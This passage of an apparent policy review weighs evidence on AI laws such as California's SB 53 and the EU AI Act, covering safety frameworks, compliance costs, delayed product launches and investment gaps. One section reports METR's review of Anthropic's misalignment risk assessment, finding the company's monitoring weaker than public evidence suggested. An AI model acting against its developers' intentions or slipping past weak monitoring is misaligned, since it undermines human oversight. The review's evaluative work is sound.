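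SB 53 has required large developers to justify such changes since January 2026. Zhu found that companies did not clearly identify 60% of changes in three revisions before that date and 67% in five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had any effect. Claude models also did much of the coding, and no other person checked it independently. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every significant change, because a general justification can omit many of them.

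SB 53 might lead companies to promise less, since it can penalise them for breaking their own frameworks. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for the law, described in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called it weaker than Anthropic's existing policy and said it had no binding provisions on internal use. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. This single disputed case does not show that SB 53 made Anthropic more cautious about its promises.

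Comparing AI developers by where they are headquartered provides little evidence about the effects of the EU's rules, because the AI Act applies to any company that sells models in the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral, the leading European developer, last for safety and gave it, xAI and DeepSeek failing grades, but the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties when the index came out.

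None of these studies measures whether models have become less dangerous. AISI reported in December 2025 that some safeguards had improved, but SB 53 had not yet taken effect and the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties.

### How much can a company's own safety report establish?

The Code and SB 53 rely on developers assessing their own risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a useful test of this approach because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of the report.

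*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developer's intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

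The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples found only in that version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers of the public version could easily have formed too favourable a view of it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

METR had much more access for two further publications in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from models automating AI research had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors.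 Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

Readers can learn from a company's report how the company reasons and which claims to test, but they cannot conclude from the report alone that a model is safe. The AI Office receives signatories' reports almost unredacted, so it is in roughly the same position as Jurkovic and colleagues. It knows more than the public but depends on the company's account unless it asks for the underlying data. Anthropic had the highest score in Stelling and colleagues' study, so other companies' reports may be even weaker evidence of safety.

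### Do companies apply EU rules worldwide?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules outside the EU. They do so because the European market is too valuable to leave and following one strict standard everywhere is often cheaper. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that the effect does not prove Europe's rules are better, since companies may comply only to protect their sales.

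The effect should be strongest where a company cannot treat regions differently. A developer normally trains a model once, so if the AI Office's requirements lead it to find and remove a dangerous ability, people in Brazil benefit too. But it can easily turn on a feature in Brazil while leaving it off in Germany.

There is little direct evidence so far. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' privacy policies still use terms from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act had left "only faint traces", and Mistral was the only company to cite it. The study predates enforcement of the Act, and companies are unlikely to describe tests for biological or cyber risks in a privacy policy.

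The overlap that CSIS found between American state bills and foreign laws is not clear evidence that the states followed Europe. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, before the EU had agreed on the AI Act, so legislators in both places may partly have copied AI companies.

### What compliance costs

In the best-known official estimates, from 2021, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. The total is about 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the think tank CEPS who had worked on the Commission's estimates replied that the €31 billion figure wrongly applied high-risk costs to AI in general.

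None of these figures covers the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added later. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes warnings from industry groups that the Act could burden start-ups, reduce investment and drive companies abroad. These were predictions by groups with an interest in lighter rules.

A rough calculation suggests that compliance costs would weigh most heavily on small companies. If a developer needed 50 people to comply, at €200,000 each per year, it would spend €10 million a year. That is 0.05% of turnover for Model B's developer, which has a turnover of €20 billion, but 10% for a company with €100 million. The Act reduces this burden by imposing lighter duties for most models, but not for a small company that trains a model using more than 10^25 operations.

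Research on the GDPR provides stronger evidence that a digital law can cause economic harm. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved launches of new apps. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared European companies with similar American ones and found that, after the law took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data than they otherwise would have. These studies are evidence that the GDPR caused these changes, but the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to far fewer companies and impose different duties, so their effects may differ.

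### Products delayed in Europe

Companies have withheld or delayed several AI products in the EU, but the best-known cases mostly involve other laws.

| Product | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after the US and UK | Questions from Ireland's data protection regulator |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Meta excluded EU users from their licences from 2024 | "Unpredictable" European regulation, after a dispute over training on personal data |
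| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the US | The Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Reached the EU and UK in February 2025, over two months after the US | OpenAI did not name a specific law |

All these delays began before the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Companies may have been preparing for the AI Act, but that cannot explain why Sora was also late in Britain, which has no such law. The companies' own explanations may be unreliable, because a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay.

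OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU five days after the duties began, and Google released Gemini 3 there that November, so the rules did not stop the leading developers from selling new models in Europe. The releases are weaker evidence about the cost of complying, because neither company had yet published a proper training summary.

### The Draghi report

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, made the most influential case that regulation holds Europe back. His report for the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. It argued that overlapping rules deter young companies, and noted that nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly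 to the United States.

Draghi could not have measured the AI Act's effects, because his report came out only a month after the Act entered into force. He also blamed expensive energy, scarce venture capital and the difficulty of expanding across 27 national markets. In September 2025, he called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules, but not in its rules for general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus later delayed the high-risk rules.

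In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford argues that Europe lags mainly because of its fragmented market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract enough foreign talent, rather than because of regulation. The lag began long before the AI Act, so her explanation fits better than one based on the Act. But it does not show that regulation is harmless, and a start-up short of capital is also less able to afford lawyers.

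### Investment and models

The United States leads by a wide margin on every measure below. The model counts and public spending figures are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The 2023 investment figures are from Draghi and cover only venture capital.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Private AI investment | $8 billion (2023) | $4.5 billion (2024) | $68 billion (2023), $109 billion (2024), $286 billion (2025) |
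| Public AI contracts, 2013–2024 | About $2.1 billion, for Europe outside the UK | $1.6 billion | $20.4 billion, including grants |

The model counts are rough. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, and Stanford HAI assigns them to countries by the location of the authors' institutions. Google DeepMind's work in London may therefore add little to the British total.

These differences between the EU and the United States are correlated with regulation, but the AI Act cannot have been their original cause because they predate it. Draghi reported that American developers had produced 73% of foundation models since 2017. In 2023, before the Act became law, the United States attracted more than eight times as much venture capital for AI as the EU.

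Britain is a useful comparison because it has no AI Act. It also produced only one notable model in 2025. In the nearest years for which figures are available, it attracted more than half as much investment as the whole EU, with about 15% of the EU's population. Lighter rules may not be the reason, since London was a financial centre and the home of DeepMind long before the two regulatory systems diverged.

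California received $218 billion of private AI investment in 2025, more than 75% of the American total (The Next Web, 2026). SB 53 was not yet in force, so this does not show that the law is harmless. China had 30 notable models, even though it has required many public chatbots to undergo official review before launch since 2023. Strict rules therefore do not necessarily prevent a country from building advanced AI.

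Several other differences could explain much of the gap:

- Capital: according to Draghi, investors raised 52% of the world's venture capital in the United States and only 5% in the EU.
- Energy: he found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and British industrial prices are also very high.
- Compute: the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.
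- Talent: it has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, although the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

These factors reinforce each other, since investors pay for data centres and researchers move to companies that have them. Regulation could also affect some of them, for example if planning rules slow the construction of data centres. This makes it very difficult to separate the effect of an AI law from the effects of other factors.

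A better test would be whether developers change their plans to avoid a legal threshold. If the EU's duties deterred ambitious projects, an unusual number of models might have training compute just below 10^25 operations. Outsiders could check this only roughly, because they have to estimate the training compute of most leading models.
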